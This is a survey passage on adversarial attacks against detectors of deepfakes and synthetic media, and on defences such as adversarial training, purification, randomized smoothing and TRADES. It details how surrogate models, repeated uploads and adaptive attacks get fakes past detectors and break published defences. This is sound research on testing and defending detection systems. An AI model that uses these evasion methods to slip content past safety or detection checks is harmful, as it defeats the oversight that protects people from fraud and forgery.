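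The resulting surrogate classified only 67% of normal digits correctly, yet the service misclassified 78.7% of the altered digits made with it. When the researchers started from images in a standard test set instead, the service misclassified 84.2%. A surrogate doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as its decision boundaries roughly match the target's.

Researchers trained surrogate models with 800 queries each and used them to alter images of digits. Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misread 96.2% and 88.9% of the altered digits, respectively. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes attacks on the same two companies' services by attackers who did not know which learning technique either service used.

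These rates are weak evidence about modern detectors of fakes. The changes were as large as 0.3 of the brightness range, almost ten times 8/255, and the images were small greyscale digits. The researchers had created the target classifiers by uploading digits to the services. The rates also include digits that the services would have misread without an attack, about 8% for Amazon and Google.

The method is still in use, though. *GradEscape* (2025) trained surrogates of text detectors from labels alone. The method's main advantage over a query attack is that the attacker needs only one set of queries to alter any number of fakes. The queries don't have to include any of those fakes, so the operator may never see a suspicious series of near-copies. An attacker can also combine the two approaches. *TIGA* (2026) takes an initial direction from surrogates and refines it using the target's outputs.

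### Choosing a surrogate

An attacker who makes no queries has to guess which available model most resembles the target. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested how well this works against four commercial cloud services, using 36,000 altered images built from 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and attack. In object recognition, the average error rate ranged from about 6% to 23% depending on the service, roughly what an attacker would get by picking a combination at random.

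No surrogate design was consistently best. Medium-depth networks sometimes did better than both shallower and deeper ones. Demontis and colleagues had found that simpler surrogates generally transfer better, but the two studies measure complexity differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

The difference between surrogate and target can greatly affect whether an attack on a generated-image detector succeeds. *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection* (De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues, 2024) compared four convolutional detectors with four built on CLIP, a public model that learned to match images with captions. Three of the four attack methods succeeded every time as white-box attacks. When attacks made on one group were tried on the other, success stayed below 46% at the weaker of two attack strengths. The convolutional detectors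 relied more on fine detail and the CLIP detectors on broader patterns, which probably explains much of the gap.

Attacks transferred better within a group, but unevenly. Three of the convolutional detectors keep the image at full resolution in their first layer, and attacks transferred well among them even though one had a different backbone (the main network that turns an image into features). Those attacks mostly failed on the fourth detector, which shrinks the image in its first layer. An attacker who knows only the name of the target's backbone may therefore choose a poor model to build the attack on.

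Mamede and colleagues separated these influences more systematically. Their 60 detectors of manipulated faces cover every combination of six backbones (three convolutional networks and three transformers), two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Pretraining, the general training a network gets before it learns its final task, used either ImageNet photographs or face recognition. Four of the training sets contained one kind of fake each, namely face swaps, faces animated to copy another person's expressions, wholly synthetic faces or edited faces, and the fifth contained all four.

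The researchers used each of 60 detectors in turn as a surrogate, altering 2,000 fakes to fool it with each of two attacks, within a perturbation budget of 8/255. They then tested the altered fakes on the other 59 detectors, which gave 3,540 surrogate-target pairs per attack. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks run together, had an average success rate of 7.21%. CW-EOT, which uses expectation over transformation, averaged 19.52%.

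They measured the effect of each shared property by comparing pairs of detectors that were alike in the other relevant respects. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rises when the surrogate and target share a property.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Same pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Same training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
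| Same family (convolutional or transformer), different backbone | 3.73 | 7.12 |

All eight increases are statistically significant. The best surrogate depends on the attack as well as the target. AutoAttack benefits most when the surrogate shares the target's backbone, and CW-EOT when it shares the target's pretraining and training data. Mamede and colleagues suggest that detectors with the same backbone react similarly to small changes, while detectors with the same data learn similar cues.

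The study found no general ranking of surrogates, so an attacker can't pick one model family as the strongest and use it against every target. For example, attacks from transformers to convolutional networks did not differ significantly from attacks in the opposite direction after correction for the number of comparisons.

### What happens with repeated attempts

The low averages apply to an attacker who picks one surrogate blindly. Mamede and colleagues also counted the fakes that passed with at least one surrogate, which represents a better-equipped attacker. A narrower version of that count, the strict oracle, excluded surrogates with the same backbone as the target and those whose training data included all of the target's manipulated images. The average success rate under the strict oracle was 64.48%.

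Their definitions leave 30 or 40 surrogates for each target, with two attacks each, so every fake had 60 or 80 chances to pass. The oracle picks a version that passes after seeing all the results. A real attacker would have to submit versions until one got through, and each failed upload would be flagged. The figure is therefore an upper limit for someone with this set of surrogates and plenty of retries.

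Feedback isn't always necessary. Someone who needs just one copy of a fake to stay online can post several versions from different accounts without knowing in advance which will pass. If ten versions each had a 19.52% chance, and the chances were independent, at least one would pass

1 − (1 − 0.1952)¹⁰ ≈ 89%

of the time. But the chances aren't independent. A fake that one version can't get past a detector is often difficult for the others too. If all ten versions worked on exactly the same fakes, the success rate would remain at 19.52%.

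The strict oracle suggests this overlap is large. If the 60 attempts were independent, a success rate of only 1.7% per attempt would reach 64%. The eligible surrogates probably did better than that on average, so many of their successes must have fallen on the same fakes.

Even with a single submission, a skilled attacker might also do better than the averages. Mamede and colleagues built each version using one surrogate, whereas an attacker can target several at once. *RAID* did this with seven detectors, and the resulting images lowered the performance of every detector tested outside that group.

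Another reason for caution is that the detectors were weak. Their average AUC on unattacked fakes of mixed types was only 0.753, or 0.626 with faces from another dataset. Of the 60 detectors, 48 were trained on one type of manipulation, although the attacked fakes covered four types equally. A weak detector may score many of the fakes it catches just above its threshold, where a small perturbation is enough to make it miss them.

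However, better detectors were not obviously safer. The 12 detectors trained on all four types had an average AUC of 0.86 on the mixed manipulations. CW-EOT attacks built on one of these detectors succeeded against another 37% of the time, the highest rate for any shared training set. It is unclear whether this would hold for a well-funded commercial detector, especially as the researchers trained each detector only once.

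### What secrecy and query limits can protect

Keeping a model's weights secret rules out white-box attacks, and keeping its backbone and training data secret seems to help too. When the oracle could use all 59 other detectors, its average success rate was 96.37%, compared with 64.48% under the strict rules. The drop was much larger for AutoAttack, whose success rate fell from 91.90% to 29.71%, than for CW-EOT, whose rate fell from 90.01% to 62.59%. Some of the drop comes from having fewer surrogates to try.

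Half of the surrogates allowed to even the strict oracle had the same pretraining as the target. This is realistic because developers often start from a public checkpoint, a set of trained weights that anyone, including an attacker, can download. In the CW-EOT results, attacks between detectors with the same pretraining succeeded 27% or 33% of the time, compared with 6% or 12% between detectors with different pretraining. Later training on fakes evidently doesn't remove all the weaknesses that a detector inherits from pretraining.

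Developers also choose from a fairly narrow range of checkpoints. Three of the seven detectors that *RAID* attacked use CLIP, as does one of the explicit-image filters that Debenedetti and colleagues tested. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) found universal perturbations that work across many CLIP models, datasets and tasks. Guessing a detector's checkpoint may therefore help an attacker more than finding out which fakes its developer collected.

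Private pretraining might give better protection, although the evidence is indirect. When Mao and colleagues attacked cloud services, starting the surrogate from public ImageNet weights changed the success rate by only about two percentage points, lowering it for object recognition and raising it for gender classification. The services may not have started from similar weights, but the researchers could not check this.

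How a detector prepares its input is also worth keeping private. *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* (Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues, 2020) found that attacks transferred less well between video detectors that cropped and resized faces differently. Attackers can partly overcome these differences with expectation over transformation.

Neekhara and colleagues also note that an operator can easily block attacks that need many queries and raw scores by restricting both. A limit of ten submissions would stop an attack that needs 328, unless the attacker had dozens of accounts. It would also slow the training of a surrogate and allow fewer retries. But it can't stop an attacker who uses public models to build a fake and submits it once, which is why *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) treats transfer as the more realistic threat.

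Hiding a detector's scores also gives limited protection, because attackers can often still see its decisions. When a platform labels or removes a video, the uploader learns that the detector caught it. The platform could delay or conceal its decisions, but that would make it harder for creators to challenge them when their authentic work is flagged.

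## How the main defences work and how they are tested

To catch a transferred fake the first time someone submits it, the operator has to change the classifier or process files before they reach it. Researchers developed most of these methods on classifiers of everyday objects. They usually judge a defence by its accuracy under attack, the share of altered test images that the classifier still labels correctly. Many published figures were far too high because developers tested their defences with weak attacks.

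### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that keep the average loss L small over labelled examples (x, y), where the loss is large when the classifier is wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced each example with the worst version of it that an attacker could make. Their min-max objective is to find the θ that minimises

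the average over (x, y) of [the maximum of L(θ, x + d, y) over all allowed changes d].

The attacker looks for the maximum inside the brackets, and the developer looks for the minimum outside them. If the developer could bring the whole expression close to zero, hardly any change within the budget would fool the classifier on data like its training data.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training loop approximates it with PGD, the many-step attack. For each batch of images, the loop does the following:

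1. It moves each image to a random point within the perturbation budget.
2. It takes several PGD steps that raise the classifier's loss.
3. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their correct labels.
4. It goes on to the next batch and attacks the updated classifier.

Mądry and colleagues used an attack on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 that took seven steps of 2/255 and could change each pixel by at most 8/255 in total. In a detector's training loop, the attack would alter fakes so that they are more likely to pass as authentic, and authentic images so that they are more likely to be flagged.

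PGD might miss the most damaging change to an image, so the researchers restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were all close together, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that other attacks that follow gradients won't do much better. Training against a weaker attack can leave a network unprotected. Networks trained against large changes made by the single-step method FGSM learned to handle only the narrow range of changes it produces, and had no resistance to PGD. Training against PGD also failed when the networks were small, and they ended up predicting the same class for every image.

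The CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under the strongest white-box attack in the study. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested this defence in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and could not refute the claim, which was unusual among the defences they examined. However, they note that training against changes with a per-pixel limit gives only partial protection against changes measured in other ways. A fake that an attacker redraws with a generative model falls outside any such limit.

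Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean data, a drop that variants such as TRADES are designed to control. It can fail completely with detectors of generated images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, tried three versions of it on four detectors, and most of the trained detectors did little better than guessing even on clean images.

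### Purification

Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and processes each input first to remove anything an attacker may have added. The simplest purifiers compress the image as a JPEG, reduce the number of brightness levels, or crop and resize the image. These steps discard fine detail, which often includes much of the attack.

These simple purifiers fail against an attacker who takes them into account. Compression involves rounding, so its output doesn't change smoothly with its input, and an attacker can't compute a useful gradient through it. But a compressed image is nearly the same as the original, so the attacker can compress the image, compute the classifier's gradient at the compressed version, and apply the resulting step to the uncompressed one. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). With averaging over random choices where necessary,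 they used it to reduce accuracy to zero against a set of purifiers, the strongest of which had been reported to keep accuracy above 60% under attack.

Newer purifiers use diffusion models, generators that learn to turn noise into images or sound by removing it gradually. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, describe the procedure. The purifier first mixes the input x with random noise,

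noisy input = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise,

where a is between 0 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, producing something close to the original that also resembles its training data.

If pixel values run from −1 to 1, an attacker's change of 8/255 of the range is 0.063. With a at 0.9, the mixing shrinks that change to 0.060 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times as large. The model can hardly recover the attacker's pattern through that much noise, so it tends to fill in ordinary detail instead.

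More noise removes more of the attack but also more of the original. An object classifier can tolerate this because a slightly redrawn dog still looks like a dog, but a detector depends on faint traces of synthesis, which the purifier may remove along with the attack. Kayhan and Yan trained their purifier on both synthetic and human speech to preserve those traces. A diffusion model is itself a generator, so it may also leave synthetic traces in authentic media. When Zhang and colleagues put DiffPure, a standard diffusion purifier, in front of their four image detectors, accuracy on clean images was only 50% to 67%.

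### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. The system makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the majority answer. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the classifier would flag a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the majority answer stays the same for any change shorter than

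R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

R is the certified radius, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A short change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can alter the answers for only a limited share of them. The guarantee therefore covers every attack within the radius, including transfer attacks and future methods.

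The radius is usually small, though. If σ is 0.25 of the brightness range and p is 99%, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 0.58. Moving all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255 gives a change of length 12.2, about 21 times the radius. A change of length 0.58 spread evenly over the image moves each value by 0.4 of a brightness step. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also criticises the method in general because its certified radii are typically smaller than changes people can't see.

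The operator also has to estimate p from a sample. If the classifier flags all 100 noisy copies in a sample, the operator can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 0.933, which reduces R to 0.38. More copies improve the estimate, but each requires another run of the classifier. A larger σ would increase the radius for the same p, but it also hides more of the evidence and makes the classifier less accurate. The guarantee covers only whether the answer changes, so a smoothed detector that misses an unaltered fake may come with a certificate for the wrong answer.

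### Ensembles and training against transfer

An ensemble combines the outputs of several classifiers. If its members have different weaknesses, an attack built on one surrogate should fool only some of them. Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment with twelve networks showed that members are too alike for this if they differ only in their random starting weights. Developers have therefore tried to make the members' outputs differ more.

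Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined three such ensembles in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The first trained its members to spread probability differently over the wrong classes. In the second, each member answered a different yes-or-no question about the classes, and the ensemble chose the class whose correct answers best matched theirs, so that a few wrong answers would not change the result. The third took a majority vote among members with different numerical precision.

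None of them withstood an attack on the whole ensemble. Running PGD on the average of the mixed-precision ensemble's three outputs cut accuracy to 1.5%. These were white-box attacks, so the results don't measure how much disagreement would hinder a transfer attack. The first two methods are also poorly suited to detectors, which have only two classes. There is only one wrong class to spread probability over, and every yes-or-no question amounts to asking whether the item is fake.

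Training can also aim directly at reducing transfer. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) does this for speech recognition, where companies often adapt a public model such as Whisper and keep the adapted version private. Across four models and three languages, attacks built on the public model raised the private models' average word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken) from 16.4% to 92.6%.

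Standard adversarial training attacks the current version of the private model at every step. TransferBreaker spends about half its training on attacks built on the public model, since that is the one attackers have. For the rest, it combines the gradients of both models, giving more weight to the public model in the early steps of each attack and to the private one later. This produces changes that work on both and are therefore likely to transfer. The loss to minimise is

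L(clean speech) + 4 · L(attacked speech) + 2.5 · D,

where D is the average squared difference between the private model's internal values for the attacked recording and the public model's internal values for the clean one. The last term keeps the attack from moving the private model's internal values far from where they should be.

TransferBreaker reduced the average word error rate under attacks from the public model to 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for standard adversarial training. On clean speech, its error rate was 18.9%, against 20.3% for standard adversarial training and 16.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. In a test using one Whisper model and Portuguese speech, a diffusion purifier raised the error rate on clean speech from 12.5% to 29.4%, and the rate under attack was still 54.4%. TransferBreaker did better, with 15.1% on clean speech and 21.7% under attack.

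Nafez and colleagues did not test detectors. But many detectors also start from public checkpoints, so their developers could try the same approach.

### Flagging inputs that look attacked

A system can also look for signs of an attack. Kayhan and Yan's method, for detectors of synthetic speech, purifies each recording lightly and compares the detector's scores before and after. Attacks are often fragile, so the score of an attacked recording tends to shift more. The system flags a recording as attacked if

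shift > m + γs,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the shift on recordings that nobody has attacked, and γ sets how strict the test is. Only flagged recordings go through strong purification before the final decision. Most authentic speech therefore reaches the detector unchanged, although the light purification takes six to nine seconds per recording on a professional graphics card.

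TRIM, which Zhang and colleagues propose for image detectors, uses the detector's score to identify attacks. They found that white-box attacks tend to produce wrong answers with unusually high confidence, while query attacks tend to produce them with unusually low confidence. TRIM treats a score at either extreme as a sign of a successful attack and reverses the detector's answer. It then blurs, crops and sometimes flips the remaining images, and reverses the answer if the output changes a lot. The risk is that a false alarm about a correctly classified image makes the answer wrong. A transferred attack might also leave the score at an ordinary level, although the second check could still catch it.

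An attacker who knows about the check can search for a change that fools the detector and also keeps the warning sign below its threshold. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that Carlini and Wagner used this approach to evade ten proposed methods of spotting adversarial examples. When Kayhan and Yan attacked their own system with knowledge of the check, it flagged 33% of the attacked recordings on one of their speech detectors, down from 93%.

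### Gradient masking

Many defences seem strong because they stop an attacker from computing a useful gradient, even though small changes that fool the classifier still exist. This is called gradient masking. For example, a detector might round every pixel value to one of ten levels. Changing a pixel slightly usually doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change may still push enough pixels to the next level to fool the detector.

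Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which a defence can do this, and a remedy for each:

- The defence includes a step such as rounding, or a numerical fault, that leaves the gradient missing or wrong. The attacker can substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, as in BPDA.
- The defence makes random choices, so a gradient computed for one choice is misleading for the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many choices.
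- The defence runs a long chain of computations that makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker can rewrite the problem in terms of other variables to avoid the chain.

Researchers examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly.

A transfer attack can expose masking. A white-box attacker knows everything a transfer attacker does and more, so a competent white-box attack should do at least as much damage. If a transfer attack does more damage, the white-box attack must be flawed, and the accuracy measured with it is too high.

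This happened with a defence called thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The developers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under white-box attack on CIFAR-10, but attacks transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained model cut accuracy to 67%. Athalye and colleagues cut it to 30% by using a smooth approximation of the encoding, whereas adversarial training without the encoding achieves roughly 50%. The developers had trained the classifier against their own weak attack, so it had little resistance to stronger ones.

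The comparison can reveal masking but can't rule it out, since the surrogate may have been a poor match. Athalye and colleagues list four other warning signs:

- a single-step attack does better than one with many steps
- random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradients miss
- a larger budget doesn't help the attacker
- an attack with no limit on its size sometimes fails.

One of the ensembles that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% when each pixel could change by half the brightness range. An attacker allowed changes that large can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier could do that well. But a defence can show none of the five signs of gradient masking and still mask gradients, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

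Gradient masking gives particularly little protection against transfer attacks, because the attacker computes gradients on a surrogate model that has no masking. A detector can therefore do very well in a careless white-box test and still be easy to fool in practice.

### Adaptive attacks

By 2020, most developers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues checked whether those tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defences published at leading conferences and, using existing techniques, reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below the reported figure. Some developers had run too few attack steps, some had optimised a quantity that didn't match what the classifier did, and some had reused an attack designed for a different defence.

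The ensemble whose training rewarded disagreement over wrong classes had a reported accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.01 of the brightness range. That figure came from an attack with ten small steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%, and increasing the number of steps to 250 cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack from different starting points cut it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then used an attack that starts from a heavily altered image and moves back towards the original, which cut accuracy to zero after a few repeats.

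No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, so the researchers concluded that nobody can automate this kind of testing. They also found that many defences that included adversarial training were weaker than adversarial training alone, for the same reason that thermometer encoding was.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) re-tested defences against visible patches that hide objects from recognition software, and found that adaptive attacks could still substantially bypass existing ones. Defences with complex or random components did relatively well, perhaps partly because they are harder to attack properly, which is also why masked gradients produce good results. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), safeguards for language models are tested even less well than image classifiers were a decade earlier. Fu and colleagues point out that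 most adaptive attacks assume full access to the model, so there is little evidence on adaptive attackers in black-box settings.

Some recent adaptive tests of defences for detectors are also weak. To test TRIM, Zhang and colleagues used one attack with a smaller budget and another that stops as soon as the detector gives the wrong answer. Neither attack included the blurring and cropping stage when computing gradients, so TRIM's high accuracy against them doesn't show that it would withstand an attack on the whole system.

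Kayhan and Yan did attack their whole system, including the defence, and this raised the equal error rate of one speech detector to 25%, compared with 4.25% under a similar attack that ignored the defence. But they used only 20 steps with eight random runs per step, and they acknowledge that a longer attack might do more damage. Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps. An attack that long would be slow, because at the speeds Kayhan and Yan report, even their 160 runs would take between a quarter of an hour and two hours per recording if done one after another. Slow defences are therefore hard to test thoroughly, although a determined attacker could wait.

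### Old examples and retrained models

Testing a retrained classifier on the adversarial examples that fooled the old version overstates its improvement, because those examples exploit the old version's weaknesses and a real attacker would build new ones. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 86.0% of images correctly when the attack came from an ordinarily trained copy, close to its 87.3% accuracy without an attack. Accuracy fell to 64.2% when the attack came from a separate copy with the same adversarial training, and to 45.8% under white-box attack.

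Nafez and colleagues found a bigger gap for a simplified version of their method that trained only on attacks against the public model. The table gives word error rates for one Whisper model on Polish speech.

| Attack | Training on public-model attacks only | Full TransferBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 12.0% |
| Built on the public model | 22.4% | 24.2% |
| Built on a surrogate trained with knowledge of the defence | 57.6% | 44.1% |
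| White-box | 65.8% | 57.5% |

The simplified version is clearly worse than the full method against an attacker who knows about the defence and trains a surrogate accordingly, but a developer who used only the public-model attacks would conclude that it was better. The full method is also far from safe against that attacker. In the tests on Polish and Portuguese, its average error rate with such surrogates was 43.1%, only slightly lower than the 45.0% of standard adversarial training.

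A fair test of a retrained detector therefore needs new attacks built on surrogates retrained in the same way. It should also include a white-box attack on the detector itself, because that attack doesn't depend on how well the tester chose the surrogates.

### What each side can change

Athalye and colleagues describe an asymmetry in which an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. Timing also favours the attacker, because the operator has to settle on a model before attackers choose their methods, and attackers can then try many surrogates on their own computers without the operator noticing.

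But the operator can retrain the model, which makes attacks built for the old version less reliable. The extra training time is considerable but often manageable. With 30 hours of speech and one consumer graphics card, a pass through the training data took Nafez and colleagues 0.4 hours for ordinary fine-tuning, 2.9 hours for standard adversarial training and 5.2 hours for TransferBreaker. Their usual four passes take less than a day with any of these methods.

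Attackers can retrain their surrogates too, but keeping the weights secret still gives some protection. Nafez and colleagues trained a surrogate with the same method, data and settings as the private Polish model, changing only the random seed. Attacks made with this surrogate produced a word error rate of 48.6%, compared with 57.5% for a white-box attack and 44.1% for attacks made with a surrogate trained on different data.

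The attacker also has to keep the fake useful: a cloned voice must still sound like the person, and a rewritten article must still make its point. This requirement often allows larger changes than the limits researchers set. In Nafez and colleagues' tests, the added noise had about 1/500 of the energy of the speech, and the words remained almost perfectly intelligible, with perhaps a faint hiss in the pauses. A fraudster on a bad phone line could add much more noise without arousing suspicion, so a defence tested only against faint changes may not stop them.

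Operators can run an improved detector on files they accepted earlier. This could expose a forged photograph months after someone posted it, but rescanning comes too late to help the victim of a fraudulent phone call.

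## Why robustness can cost accuracy on clean data

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on clean data. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured the drop on CIFAR-10 in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Their undefended network classified 92.20% of clean images correctly. They also trained the same design against white-box attacks of three sizes and tested each version against attacks of the size it had trained on.

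| Budget | Clean accuracy after adversarial training | Accuracy under attack after adversarial training | Undefended network under the same attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

Using clean images for half of each training batch recovered part of the lost accuracy. At the largest budget, clean accuracy rose to 84.72%, but accuracy under attack fell to 37.56%.

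At 8/255, the defended network loses 12.6 points of accuracy on clean images and gains 41.9 points on attacked ones, so it makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers have altered more than about 23% of the images it receives. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, point out that attacked inputs are rare in most systems, so a designer who faces such a loss might give up on robustness. It therefore matters whether the loss comes from the task itself or from how developers train classifiers, because developers can change only the training.

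### A task where the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues argue that for some tasks no training method can avoid the loss of clean accuracy. They prove this for an invented task with two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature and n weak ones. The strong feature equals the true class with probability p and the opposite class otherwise. Each weak feature is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a small average, η in class +1 and −η in class −1.

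With n = 10,000, η = 0.03 and p = 0.95, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it typically lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero and gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier will rely mostly on the weak features, since the strong one is right only 95% of the time.

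An attacker who can move every value by 2η, or 0.06, can shift the average of each weak feature from η to −η, so the weak features look exactly as they would in the other class. A classifier that averages them is then right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign, because changing it would take a move of at least 1.

No other classifier can avoid this problem. On clean data, the strong feature contradicts the weak ones in 5% of cases, and in those cases the weak ones are right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong in only 1% of all cases, so it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of these conflicts. Under attack, the strong feature is right and the weak ones are wrong in 95% of cases. The classifier can't distinguish these conflicts from the clean ones, so it again follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time. It is therefore right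 in at most a fifth of these conflicts, or 19% of all cases. In the remaining 5% of cases, both the strong and weak features are wrong.

In general, if clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p),

where robust accuracy means accuracy under the worst allowed attack. With p = 0.95, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. One that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both. More data would not raise these limits, because they follow from the task and not from the size of the sample.

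The weak features are non-robust, so an attack on them would transfer to any classifier that learns this task by ordinary training.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers of handwritten 5s and 7s. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the digit, while the adversarially trained one ignored pixels whose correlation was below a threshold. They also trained ordinary classifiers on only the most informative pixels. As they added weaker ones, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

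People recognise objects accurately and small pixel changes don't mislead them, which seems to contradict the idea that robustness reduces accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because machines also use fragile cues that people ignore.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ordinary classifiers of ImageNet photographs and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. On one of its fitted curves, the change needed to fool a classifier shrinks by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The networks also differed in design, so something other than accuracy may explain this correlation.

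### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the trade-off into a setting that developers can adjust. Their method, TRADES, starts from the robust error, which is the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong under the worst allowed attack. They split it into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

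Natural error is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to push them across.

Reducing robust error can increase natural error, the error on clean data. For example, inputs might be spread evenly along a line cut into strips of width ε, with the two classes alternating between strips. A classifier that follows the strips has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can move any input into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that gives every input the same label has natural and robust errors of 50% each.

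Neither error changes smoothly with the network's weights, so TRADES replaces both with smooth approximations and minimises

the average over (x, y) of [L(f(x), y) + β · the maximum of L(f(x), f(x + d)) over all allowed changes d].

Here f(x) is the network's output, and L is large when its two arguments differ. The first term favours correct answers on clean data. The second penalises the network if an attacker can change its output, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms. Standard adversarial training, with its min-max objective, has no such weight because its loss covers only attacked inputs. Developers can also compute the second term in TRADES on unlabelled data.

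Zhang, Xing and colleagues tried ten values of β on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255. The table shows four of them.

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under white-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As robustness increases, each further point gained lowers accuracy on clean images by much more. Going from 0.1 to 1 raises accuracy under attack by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4, while going from 3 to 5 raises accuracy under attack by one point and lowers clean accuracy by two. On handwritten digits, an easier task, clean accuracy stayed above 99% throughout.

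A low β may be enough against some transfer attacks. With a larger network and β = 1, clean accuracy was 88.64%, which is 6.7 points lower than the 95.29% of an undefended version. Attacks transferred from the undefended network reduced accuracy only to 87.60%, so the defence stopped nearly all the damage from an ordinary surrogate. But the low setting protects much less if the attacker trains the surrogate adversarially. Attacks transferred from an adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 70.14%, and a white-box attack reduced it to 48.90%.

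### Too little data

Some researchers think the loss comes mainly from small training sets. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one, whatever the training method or type of model. In their simplified task, each class is a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. A single labelled example can be enough to tell the clouds apart accurately, but robustness takes more examples as the number of dimensions grows. With unlimited data, a classifier could be both accurate and robust on this task, unlike on the one that Tsipras and colleagues invented.

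*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) gives an example of how a shortage of data could reduce clean accuracy. Ordinary training fits a simple line through a few points and predicts well along the whole line. Robust training must also keep the answer constant around each point, which produces a staircase. With few points, the staircase predicts poorly where there are no data. With points along the whole line, the staircase would be more accurate than the ordinary fit.

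The extra data points don't need human labels. In robust self-training, the developer trains an ordinary model on the labelled data, uses it to label a large unlabelled collection, and then trains a robust model on both. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that in linear regression this method achieves the best possible robust error with no loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports that the method improved both clean accuracy and robustness at every size of labelled training set. These gains are over standard adversarial training, not over an undefended network.

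Detector developers could easily collect unlabelled media, but the labels would come from an ordinary detector. The robust detector would then learn the ordinary detector's mistakes on media from unfamiliar generators.

Other experiments seem to show the opposite effect of sample size. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they had few training images, especially of handwritten digits, because the altered images acted as extra training data. As the training set grew, the gain became a loss. Both results could be right if the loss of accuracy first grows as data is added, then shrinks once there is much more.

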